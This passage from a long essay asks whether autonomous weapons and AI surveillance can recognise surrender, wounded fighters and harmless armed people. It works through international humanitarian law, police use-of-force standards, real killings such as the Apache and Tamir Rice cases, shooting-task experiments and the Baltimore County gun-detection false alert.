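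Heller defended comparing humans with machines, and attributed to critics of autonomous weapons such claims as "only humans have morality" and "only humans suffer". Schwarz and Renic object in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that this inverts the critics' position, which is about what is wrong with the weapons. Purves and colleagues can use the same defence, because they need to claim only that soldiers can kill for the right reasons, not that they usually do.

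Another objection is that the machine needs no reasons of its own because its commander has some. If an officer sends it to stop an invasion, the killing has a good purpose, just as it would if he fired a missile. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* argues that using autonomous weapons may fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but concedes that the strongest version of this argument works only if we think of the robot itself as doing the killing, rather than as the means by which a commander kills.

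Purves and colleagues compare an ordinary landmine with an imaginary autonomous one that can tell lawful targets from everyone else. Their objection applies only to the autonomous mine, because it selects whom to kill and the ordinary mine does not. They accept that the autonomous mine might still be better overall, because it would spare civilians.

That concession makes their position more plausible, but the distinction it rests on is less secure. A commander who orders an artillery barrage does not choose individual victims either, and his reasons for ordering it have to apply to whoever is there. A commander's reasons for using an autonomous weapon could apply to its victims in the same way. They would apply to Graves's bather because he was an enemy soldier, though the commander would not have judged whether to kill a man in his bath.

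The argument may also count against machines that nobody wants to ban. A driverless car does not act for reasons, and in an emergency it may have to swerve towards one person to avoid another. Purves and colleagues answer that they object only to machines making life-or-death decisions, and that other considerations can outweigh even this objection. Cars seldom have to make such decisions, and safer driving could easily justify the exceptions. They cite Google's early driverless cars, which had covered more than 700,000 miles without an accident. A human driver would be expected to have about 2.5 accidents over that distance.

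The reply permits driverless cars, but it could also permit autonomous weapons. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine could be permissible overall if it were significantly better morally than human soldiers, for example because it made fewer mistakes, but they do not say how many fewer. Their objection always counts against using such a machine, but they do not say how much, so a government could not use it to decide whether to buy one that wrongly kills half as many people as soldiers do.

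The argument also gives no protection to the soldier caught off guard. If the sergeant shot Graves's German to win a just war, he may have acted for exactly the right reasons. The argument does bear on mercy in one respect. Purves and colleagues note that nobody would deserve praise if a machine behaved admirably, and they call this a "merit gap". They regard it as much less serious than having nobody to blame for a wrongful killing.

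## A fighter who is surrendering or wounded

The law allows an attack on a bathing soldier but protects one who surrenders. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat (out of the fight). Killing a fighter who has surrendered is also a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Lawyers have therefore already written down one of the exceptions that Sharkey thought too numerous to list, but soldiers, and any machine that replaces them, still have to recognise the people it covers.

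### What Article 41 requires

Article 41 protects a fighter who is hors de combat, meaning that he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. An attacker must spare anyone he recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat.

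Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, traces the rule against attacking people who surrender to military necessity and humanity, which usually conflict but agree here. Killing someone who has left the fight brings no military advantage and offends his dignity. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, adds that accepting surrender saves lives on the winning side because the fighting stops sooner.

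The treaties say little about what counts as surrendering, and most military manuals are no more helpful. Buchan draws three questions from what states do and say:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
2. Could the other side reasonably be expected to notice it in the circumstances?
3. Has he submitted unconditionally to the other side's authority?

On the first question, the person surrendering has to show that he is doing so. Retreating is not enough, and attackers generally do not have to offer an enemy the chance to surrender, however badly he is losing.

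The second allows for the confusion of battle. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. An official American report said the issue was "one of reasonableness", since a last-minute surrender is hard to see and an assault is hard to stop. Buchan thinks a commander who has his enemy pinned down may have to check for signs of surrender through binoculars or night-vision goggles, if he has them and has time. By that reasoning, an army might owe more care when it sends a machine with excellent sensors.

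The third question requires surrender to continue. Buchan reads state practice as treating a refusal to obey a captor's reasonable instructions, such as an order to kneel, as a hostile act. Similarly, the British army's legal director said of the 1982 Falklands War that troops still under fire could stay in their positions and tell surrendering Argentines to come forward, provided this did not expose them to crossfire. A machine must be able to give instructions to apply this test, and it will still meet people who are deaf, terrified or unable to understand them.

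### Why the rule still needs judgement

Armies widely accept that a fighter who lays down his weapons and raises his hands is surrendering. But *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) quotes an official commentary on the Protocol that allows a soldier caught by surprise to surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. A tank crew may surrender by turning the gun away and climbing out. A machine that recognised surrender only by raised hands and the absence of a rifle would therefore miss some genuine surrenders.

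A white flag is hard for a machine to interpret because armies disagree about what it means. In the Dominican Republic's military manual it is a sign of surrender, while in the American manual it shows only a wish to negotiate. The British manual gives the American meaning but adds that individual soldiers or small parties now use the flag to surrender. A machine programmed with the American meaning could kill a Dominican soldier who followed his own manual and waved a white flag to surrender.

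Another problem is that some members of a group may surrender while others keep fighting. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. Apparently one group wanted to surrender and another did not. If the men with the flag fired, they committed treachery, but if the shots came from others who did not know about the flag, there was no treachery. The British could lawfully have attacked those still fighting, even at some risk to those who had surrendered, as long as the expected harm to them was not excessive. A machine would therefore have to track which individuals had surrendered, because it could not correctly classify the whole trench as either hostile or surrendered.

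A wounded man may not be able to signal. His wound gives him legal protection only if it leaves him unable to defend himself, and a man lying beside his rifle may be dying or waiting for someone to come closer. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, in a commentary excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, argues that the law requires no particular signal when attackers can plainly see that a person is out of the fight. But attackers may need to observe him closely to see that.

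Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This proxy would pick out the wounded man as readily as a sentry, and also someone who had just dropped his rifle at his feet. A better program would watch whether the man's hand moved towards the weapon. A machine on its own can wait, as it could with the child carrying a rifle, but soldiers advancing past him may not have the time.

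### Why pretending to surrender is a separate offence

Someone who fakes surrender to attack has committed a hostile act, so Article 41 no longer protects him. Article 37 also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. This ban is needed because the people who suffer most from a fake surrender are often those who later try to surrender honestly.

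Jasutis and colleagues describe at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003 in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and then opened fire on approaching American marines, killing some of them. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did anything unexpected while surrendering. In Sri Lanka in 2001, the head of the army said that Tamil Tiger rebels often hid suicide bombers among people giving themselves up, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking prisoners. He also had an interest in saying this, because his army was reporting many dead rebels and very few captured ones.

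### The men in the dump truck

On 22 February 2007 an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse attacked two men near Baghdad whom the Americans had linked to a mortar attack. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) reconstructs the attack from military logs published by WikiLeaks. The crew fired at the men's dump truck and reported that the men "came out wanting to surrender". Headquarters cleared the crew to attack because a military lawyer had said that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were "still valid targets". A missile missed, the men ran into a shack, and the crew got permission to fire again and killed them both. Channel 4 News could not independently verify the logs.

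The lawyer was almost certainly wrong. Claude Bruderlein, a humanitarian policy specialist at Harvard, told the Bureau that a fighter who surrenders is protected whether or not the attacker can take prisoners. Other American crews had accepted surrenders. Six weeks earlier, two men had surrendered to a helicopter that had fired rockets at their truck, and ground troops came to detain them. In another log, a crew kept a surrendering man in sight until troops arrived.

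The American manual supports the lawyer a little, because it says that accepting a surrender must be feasible. Jasutis and colleagues illustrate this with soldiers who fire an anti-aircraft gun at one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second crew can hardly land and take them prisoner. But the Apache crew had time to ask for instructions and stayed for about 20 minutes after destroying the shack.

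The men's behaviour is a better argument for the crew. According to a fuller version of the log in Common Dreams (2010), they got back into the truck and drove north before headquarters cleared the attack. The extracts that the Bureau and Channel 4 News published leave this out. The Oxford scholar Adam Roberts called the lawyer's reasoning "dogmatic and wrong", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering*. But he also thought that driving off would have cast doubt on the men's surrender, since they might have had weapons in the truck and intended to rejoin the fight. They may also have driven off because the helicopter had just shot at them and nobody had told them where to go.

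The case poses a problem for both sides of the argument about machines. The crew apparently understood what the men wanted, as Sharkey would expect of people, but killed them because a human expert gave it a bad rule. A machine with the same rule would have killed them without asking anyone. With the correct rule, it would have held fire when they came out, but Roberts's question about the truck would then have arisen, and the text of Article 41 does not settle it.

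The logs are also a poor basis for training a machine or measuring how well people do. In July 2004 an Apache killed a man who had got out of his car. According to the Bureau, a leaked video shows him with his hands behind his head, while Channel 4 News describes them as raised and cautions that he only appears to be surrendering. The log lists him as an enemy killed and contains nothing about his hands. A program trained on it would treat the shooting as a correct decision.

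### Three hostages in Gaza

Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, on 15 December 2023. According to the Israeli army, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz were shirtless, and one of them held a stick with a white cloth on it. A soldier took them for a threat and opened fire, killing two. The third fled wounded into a building and called for help in Hebrew. The battalion commander ordered his men to stop shooting, but when the hostage came back out they killed him too. The army's inquiry found that the soldiers who fired had not heard the order because of noise from a nearby tank.

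The hostages were civilians, so the law protected them whether or not they surrendered. But they signalled surrender about as clearly as unarmed people can, since they were shirtless and visibly not wearing bombs. The army said that the shooting broke its rules of engagement, so a rule against it already existed. The soldiers had also been told to expect tricks, and fear of one seems to have outweighed what they could see.

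A machine that treated bare chests, empty hands and a white cloth as signs of surrender might well have spared all three men, and the tank's noise would not have stopped it from receiving a radio order to cease fire. This is a reasonable argument for machines, but it holds only if their designers do not share the soldiers' suspicion. A machine programmed to treat any approaching man as a likely bomber would have made the same mistake.

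### Surrendering to a drone or a robot

The war in Ukraine has shown that soldiers can surrender to an aircraft. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut had gestured to plead with the operators of a drone above him. They dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines while his own side fired at him.

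In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, and no infantry. As another robot approached, the surviving Russians held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender, and drones led them away. This account comes from the brigade, which had an obvious interest in publicising it.

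In both cases people controlled the machines remotely and decided what the gestures or the cardboard meant. An operator could read a handwritten sign even though nobody had programmed a drone to look for one. The incidents show that an army can accept a surrender without a soldier present, which weakens the old excuse about capture. They support the idea of taking soldiers out of danger while leaving them in charge, but they are not evidence that a machine can recognise surrender by itself.

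### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow grants that autonomous weapons may become good at distinguishing military from civilian targets. He argues that recognising surrender would still be hard, because a machine must determine what people are doing as well as what they are. Sharkey had made this point more briefly in 2012, when he included wounded and surrendering combatants among the people robots could not recognise.

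According to Sparrow, someone who surrenders means to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, means the enemy to perceive this, and means to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. Surrender resembles a promise because making the right sign sincerely in the right conditions is enough to change a person's status. The signs vary between countries and kinds of unit, so Sparrow concludes that the machine has to recognise the intention behind a gesture.

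Sparrow wrote in 2015 that the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving platform in natural light. That part of the argument is out of date, because vision software has since improved greatly. It can probably recognise raised hands in a clear picture, but smoke, darkness and unfamiliar gestures are still harder for it to handle.

Sparrow's account of the third intention also suggests a reply to him. A person who wants to surrender is trying to be understood, so he will repeat himself, exaggerate and copy whatever he thinks will work. The coerced child and the men at the funeral were not signalling to anyone, and an observer had to work out what was going on. Surrender is therefore one of the easier exceptions for a machine, as long as the signal is honest.

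Sparrow warns that troops could fake surrender whenever a machine arrived and resume fighting when it left. A machine might reasonably spare anyone who signals surrender until that person commits a hostile act, because Article 41 refers to what a person expresses. It would sometimes lose a fight or be destroyed, but suspicion of a trick would not lead it to kill someone who had genuinely surrendered. This policy is much less attractive when the machine is guarding people.

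Even an honest surrender to a machine could cause trouble if nobody comes to collect the prisoners. Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Sparrow describes three standards a machine might have to meet. It could match what soldiers actually achieve, match what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or come close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered. He associates the first standard with Arkin and with people who judge rules of war by their consequences. People who think each individual is owed protection should demand at least the second.

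The first standard is the natural way to judge whether a machine would reduce deaths, but its human average would include the lawyer's advice in 2007 and the shootings in Gaza. An army that accepted this standard would be building its own negligence into the specification. The standard is also hard to use, because an army whose logs omit surrenders cannot work out how often its soldiers ignore them. The second standard seems fairer, since sending a machine should not reduce what an army owes to the people it fights.

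Reliability may matter less if a person has looked at the target just before launching the weapon. Sparrow describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash" and compares it to a torpedo, which might run for 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders after the launch, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a "long leash" may roam for weeks and strike targets that nobody has examined. Sparrow worries that if the people it meets have no effective way to surrender, launching it could come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

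Sparrow adds that the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered rises with the number of possible targets, however good the machine is. Suppose each target has a 2% chance of having surrendered when the machine reaches it, and the machine misses one surrender in ten. The chance of a wrongful attack is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, for each target. Over *n* targets, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 18% for 100 targets and 63% for 500. Soldiers who attacked 500 targets would make mistakes too, so this doesn't show that machines are worse, but a commander who releases such a machine for a long campaign should expect it to kill people who have surrendered. Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about whether this can be acceptable.

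### Agreed signals and other workarounds

Requiring a person to approve every attack would solve the problem, but the machine could then no longer fight without a radio link or faster than people can think, and those abilities are two of the main reasons for building it. The machine could instead attack only people who are firing. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever it appeared, a tactic Sparrow considers entirely ethical and not perfidy. The engineer John Canning suggested that machines should destroy weapons and spare the people holding them, for example by cutting up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this is practical.

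Another possibility is a radio beacon that transmits an internationally agreed surrender signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could easily carry one. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine that every infantry unit would have one, and "wildly implausible" that insurgents would. The beacon would also have to become the only way to surrender to a machine, or the machine would still need to recognise raised hands. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery had died, could then do nothing to save himself.

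Surrender beacons would be easier to abuse than raised hands. A man who stands in the open with his arms up gives up his cover and usually his weapon, which is some evidence that he is really surrendering. A unit could switch on a beacon from inside a bunker while keeping both. The machine could also require people to come out, but it would then have to judge what they were doing, which the beacon was supposed to make unnecessary. The machine's recordings could help prosecutors punish cheats, unless the cheats destroyed it before it could transmit the recordings.

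Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to settings in which surrender is easy to recognise or hardly ever arises. A submarine crew can surrender by surfacing and coming on deck, while aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender. This limit is sensible, but it keeps the weapons out of towns and villages, where most of the cases that call for sparing an armed person occur.

### A machine that can only refuse

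In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose weapon software that can only veto an attack. A person chooses the target in the usual way, and the software checks for anything that makes the attack clearly impermissible, such as a red cross, a protected site or people surrendering. If it finds one, the weapon does not carry out the attack. The software could be added to an ordinary guided missile as well as to a robot.

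The proposal is most useful after a weapon has been launched. Nobody can call back an ordinary torpedo, but one that could recognise a surrender might turn aside. This would not replace human judgement, because nobody can change the decision by then. Before launch, the software gives a second opinion on the decision to fire. It might have stopped the first shots at the hostages in Gaza, and it could have blocked the attack on the men in Iraq when they came out of their truck.

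Software that can veto an attack is better suited to recognising protected symbols than surrender, because people designed the symbols to be recognised from a distance. With surrender, it would have all the same difficulties with white flags, mixed groups and wounded men. Missed cases would matter less than in a machine that chooses its own targets, unless people relied on the veto and checked targets less carefully.

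False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose ten of 1,000 ordered attacks would hit people who are surrendering. If software catches nine of the ten but also sees a surrender in 5% of the other 990 cases, it will wrongly block about 50 attacks, and roughly five in six of its vetoes will be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could get soldiers killed, and enemies who knew which signs triggered a veto could deliberately cause more of them.

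An army would therefore probably want its operators to be able to override the machine's veto. That would suit Scholz and Galliott's aim of leaving the choice of target to people, but operators who had seen five false alarms for every real one would soon override it out of habit. In the 2007 case, the crew already knew that the men wanted to surrender, so a veto would have given them no new information. If the lawyer had then advised them to override it, the men would have been no safer.

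## Armed people who face police officers

Outside war, nobody is a lawful target in the way that an enemy fighter is. A man with a pistol on his belt may be a security guard, an off-duty officer or, in much of the United States, any member of the public who chooses to carry one. A police officer may shoot him only because of what he is about to do, and the officer cannot tell that from the pistol alone.

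Policing therefore reverses the problem Sharkey described. A machine that attacks fighters by default needs a complete list of exceptions, whereas police rules ban shooting by default and list the few conditions that lift the ban. If the list omits a condition, the officer holds fire, which does harm only when someone needed protection. This makes the rules much easier to write, though a machine would still have to recognise the conditions.

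### The international and American standards

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) tell officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Officers may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or prevent their escape. They may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before firing, they must identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time to obey it, unless that would endanger someone or be clearly pointless.

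The principles are not a treaty, but according to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law. They closely resemble the rule that worked best for the Taliban's young scout. One principle presupposes a human officer, because it forbids governments to punish anyone who refuses an unlawful order to shoot. That protection is irrelevant to a machine that always obeys, although a machine with a veto could serve some of the same purpose.

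American constitutional law is looser. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a case about an officer who shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing a burglary, the Supreme Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) added that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. An officer who makes a reasonable mistake therefore does not violate the Constitution, even if he kills someone harmless. The Court counts a warning in the officer's favour, but as one circumstance among many, whereas the United Nations requires warnings, with exceptions.

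### Two seconds on a doorsill

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned how much of an encounter a court should consider. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. Two seconds later he began firing into the car, though he could not see inside because his head was above the roof. He fired twice and killed Barnes.

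The lower courts considered only those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because a man clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" approach, holding that courts must weigh all the circumstances, including earlier events, which can make ambiguous conduct look threatening or innocuous. It gave an example that favoured the police, a 2014 case in which officers shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. He had just led them on a five-minute chase at speeds sometimes above 100 miles per hour and was still trying to get away.

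The Court also repeated its earlier view that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" or "on/off switch" for excessive force. The decision is about how courts should judge a shooting after it has happened, and it doesn't stop a police department from giving its officers stricter and simpler orders, such as never to shoot into a moving car. It is therefore weaker support for Sharkey than it may seem, because it doesn't rule out writing some of the right answers down beforehand.

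The rule that the Court struck down was also bad because it ignored relevant information. A program that judged each frame of video separately would have the same fault, unless it also considered the reason for the stop, the previous ten minutes and the radio traffic. But the Court did not assign weights to these circumstances or say which others might count, so a programmer cannot extract a formula from the opinion. Lawyers call such an open-ended test a standard rather than a rule.

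The Court left open the important question of whether it counts against an officer if he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. Rules written in advance can be most useful here, because a rule against jumping onto a moving car is much easier to write than a rule for when an officer on one may shoot.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the decision but stressed how few good options an officer has when a driver pulls away. The officer can let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tyres or try to stop the car by jumping on it or reaching in, and each option endangers somebody. Kavanaugh added that more drivers would flee if officers were known to let them go. A machine at the roadside would remove the danger to the officer but not the danger to anyone else. Kavanaugh cited a newspaper's report that more than 500 bystanders died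 in police chases from 2017 through 2022, and a chase by a machine could kill bystanders just as easily.

### Tamir Rice

On 22 November 2014 a man in Cleveland, Ohio, called the police about someone in a park who was pointing a pistol at people. He said the gun was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker did not pass on either remark. Two officers, Timothy Loehmann and Frank Garmback, heard only that a Black male was pulling a gun out of his trousers and pointing it at people.

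Garmback drove across the grass and stopped within a few feet of Tamir Rice, who was 12. Loehmann took him for an adult reaching for a gun at his waist, and shot him within about two seconds of arriving. Rice died the next day. His gun was an airsoft replica that fired plastic pellets and lacked the orange tip that marks such guns as toys. The county prosecutor, Timothy McGinty, called the case a "perfect storm of human error", and a grand jury declined to charge either officer.

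Loehmann did not know that the gun was a replica. He could hardly have seen this in two seconds, and a camera would probably have done no better, because replicas are designed to look real. Rice's case resembles the case of the child with the empty rifle, except that here somebody had already suspected the truth and told the police. Under the American standard, a court considers only what the officer knew at the time, so it would judge Loehmann without considering the caller's doubts. A machine connected to the emergency line would have received the whole call, and it would be hard to excuse its designers if they had programmed it to ignore those doubts.

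The caller's remarks were a good reason to stop further away, take cover and shout a warning, although he might have been wrong, and officers who treat every reported gun as a toy will eventually be shot. Both officers said that they had shouted commands, but two seconds gave a frightened 12-year-old almost no time to obey, and the United Nations' principles require enough time for a warning to be observed. No one in the park was under fire, so waiting would probably have done little harm. The most important decision may therefore have been where to park, and a police department can write a rule about that.

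### Johnny Hurley

The second killing is harder to blame on haste. On 21 June 2021, Ronald Troyke ambushed and killed a police officer, Gordon Beesley, in a shopping district of Arvada, Colorado. Troyke then took a rifle from his truck. Johnny Hurley, who was lawfully carrying a handgun, ran towards him and shot him. Hurley picked up the rifle, perhaps so that Troyke could not use it.

Kraig Brownlow, an Arvada officer in a nearby police office, looked out and saw a man with a handgun and a rifle. According to Alexis King, the district attorney, Brownlow thought the man was a gunman preparing to shoot again. Brownlow fired without a warning and killed Hurley. King concluded that Brownlow's belief was reasonable and did not charge him.

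Brownlow was right about almost everything he saw. Hurley had two real guns, one of them the gunman's rifle, but Brownlow did not know that Hurley had just ended the attack. Recognising guns perfectly would not have saved Hurley, and a machine that detected them more reliably would have been more likely to treat him as a threat.

Hurley's purpose would have been fairly clear to anyone who had watched him over the previous minute, as he shot Troyke and then picked up the rifle. *Barnes v. Felix* requires courts to consider this kind of context, but an officer who looks out of a door halfway through has to act on what he can see. A system receiving pictures from several cameras might have followed both men throughout, and it would not have needed much insight into Hurley's mind to recognise his purpose.

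A warning might have saved Hurley too, since he would probably have put down the rifle for a policeman. But Brownlow had reason to fear that shouting would draw rifle fire, and the United Nations' principles allow an officer to skip the warning if it would put him at undue risk. Both the international and the American standard may therefore permit an officer to kill someone who has just stopped an attack. A rule that always required a warning would better protect people like Hurley, but it would sometimes get officers killed by real attackers. The rule would be sensible for a machine on its own, because the machine can be replaced.

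### Shoot or don't-shoot experiments

Two famous killings are little evidence of how often officers make such mistakes. Psychologists have tried to study the decision to shoot in the laboratory, mainly to find out whether race affects it. For *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues built a simple video game in which a man appears against an ordinary background, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Some of the men are Black and some are white, and half are armed. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire.

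In the first experiment, students playing the game had 850 milliseconds to respond and made few errors. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers cut the time to about 630 milliseconds, the errors also showed bias, with players shooting unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

The scoring favoured shooting. A player gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for failing to, a difference of 50 points. A player gained 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him, a difference of 25. By the reasoning behind the earlier threshold formula, a player who wants the most points should shoot whenever the probability of a gun is above 25/(25 + 50), or one in three. Since half of the men are armed, a player who cannot see what a man is holding does best to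 shoot him, which a police force would not want its officers to do.

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll et al., 2007) compared police officers with civilians on the same kind of game and found that the officers were faster and more accurate overall. Both groups showed racial bias in their speed, but only the civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one. The paper suggests that training improves the final decision without removing the stereotype that slows people down.

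Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) combined 42 shooting task studies in a meta-analysis, *Is the evidence from racial bias shooting task studies a smoking gun?* On average, participants were slightly quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and slightly slower to spare unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. They also set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. But across all the studies, there was no clear racial difference in how often participants shot unarmed men, the error that matters most outside the laboratory.

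More realistic experiments have not always matched the results from the games. For *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), Lois James and colleagues tested 80 officers with life-sized video scenes and handguns adapted for a simulator. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. They knew researchers were watching, and may have been more careful than they would be on a street at night. The game and simulator results could both be accurate, since pressing a button in under a second is a different task from watching a scene unfold.

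The experiment most relevant to Rice's case, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), is about information, not race. Paul Taylor ran 306 officers through a simulated call in which a man pulls a phone from his pocket. About 28% of the officers who had no further description of the man shot him, compared with 62% of those told by the dispatcher that he seemed to be holding a gun and 6% of those told about a phone. Taylor used a single ambiguous scene, so these are not error rates for police work in general, but the tenfold difference between the two messages is too large to dismiss.

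The standard game also does not test whether people can recognise an armed person who should live, which is the problem Hurley's case raises. Every armed man in the game is a threat and shooting him is always correct, so a machine that can tell a gun from a wallet could get a perfect score and still have killed Hurley.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Machines now do part of this task in American schools. Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert software to search images from thousands of school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School, who was eating crisps with three friends after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and found no weapon.

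The software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present, according to a lawsuit the four boys filed in November 2026 (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The state's inspector general for education found that the crisp packet alone had not caused the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The company told the newspaper that the lighting had made the packet look like a gun. When police showed Allen the picture, he said it looked like a bag of crisps.

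Several people had a chance to correct the mistake. The times in the table come from the school district, except for the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit.

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | Looked at the image and forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative | Saw that there was no threat and cancelled the alert |
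| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the original alert to the school's police officer |
| By 7:21 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, which sent officers |
| 7:23 | First patrol officer | Arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Three people whose job was to check the alert correctly cancelled it within two minutes, using the same image that had misled the company's reviewers. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff are supposed to validate or cancel each alert. Principals received alerts only to keep them informed.

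It failed because the original alert was still there for someone else to open. The principal watched the video on a phone and zoomed in, which the inspector general found could cause a user to miss the message saying that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the message only after the police had cleared the grounds. Omnilert's software did send a doubtful image to people for checking, as its designers intended, and those people cancelled the alert. But a system that lets anyone reopen a cancelled alert without an obvious warning is badly designed, however accurate its detector is.

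The police department already had the information that would have stopped its officers but, as with Rice, the officers on the scene did not know what someone else in the system knew. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* names a police sergeant, Christopher Robinson, as one of the three people who cancelled the alert, and the inspector counted ten police among the fifteen people who received the notification. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the inspector's findings place it earlier.

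The patrol officers had a false report of an armed person, much like those in Taylor's experiment, but did not shoot. Allen and his friends raised their hands and obeyed. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The remark points to a weakness in judging by all the circumstances. Courts may treat flight as evidence of danger, but a boy could also run because strangers are pointing guns at him, and the false alert would have made his fear look like guilt.

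### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if guns are rare. Let *b* be the share of observed objects that are guns, *s* the share of guns that the software flags, and *f* the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged object is really a gun is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a school system's cameras record a million objects in people's hands in a year, of which ten are guns. The software flags 90% of the guns and one in 1,000 harmless objects. It then flags nine guns and about 1,000 harmless objects, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct.

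Suppose reviewers dismiss 96% of the false alarms without dismissing any real guns, and a second group then dismisses 95% of the remaining false alarms.

| Stage | Guns | Harmless objects | Share that are guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the software | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the company's review | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Left after the school's review | 9 | 2 | 82% |

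The last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the second group is as likely to catch a mistake the first group missed as any other mistake. An object that looked like a gun to the software and the first reviewers will often fool the next person too. In 2025, a rival system called ZeroEyes mistook a clarinet for a gun at a Florida middle school, and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection, a check that apparently failed.

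Baltimore County's real figures are even lower. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it then forwarded to the schools required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required notifying the police. Some of the other alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a second look, so the lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of the alerts as false positives.

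These figures also make the 90% probability on Allen's alert hard to take literally. If the software's probabilities were accurate, about nine in ten alerts with that rating would involve a gun. Nobody has published the other alerts' ratings, which may have been much lower. More likely, the number measures how closely an object resembles the guns in the software's training pictures, and doesn't reflect how rarely pupils carry guns.

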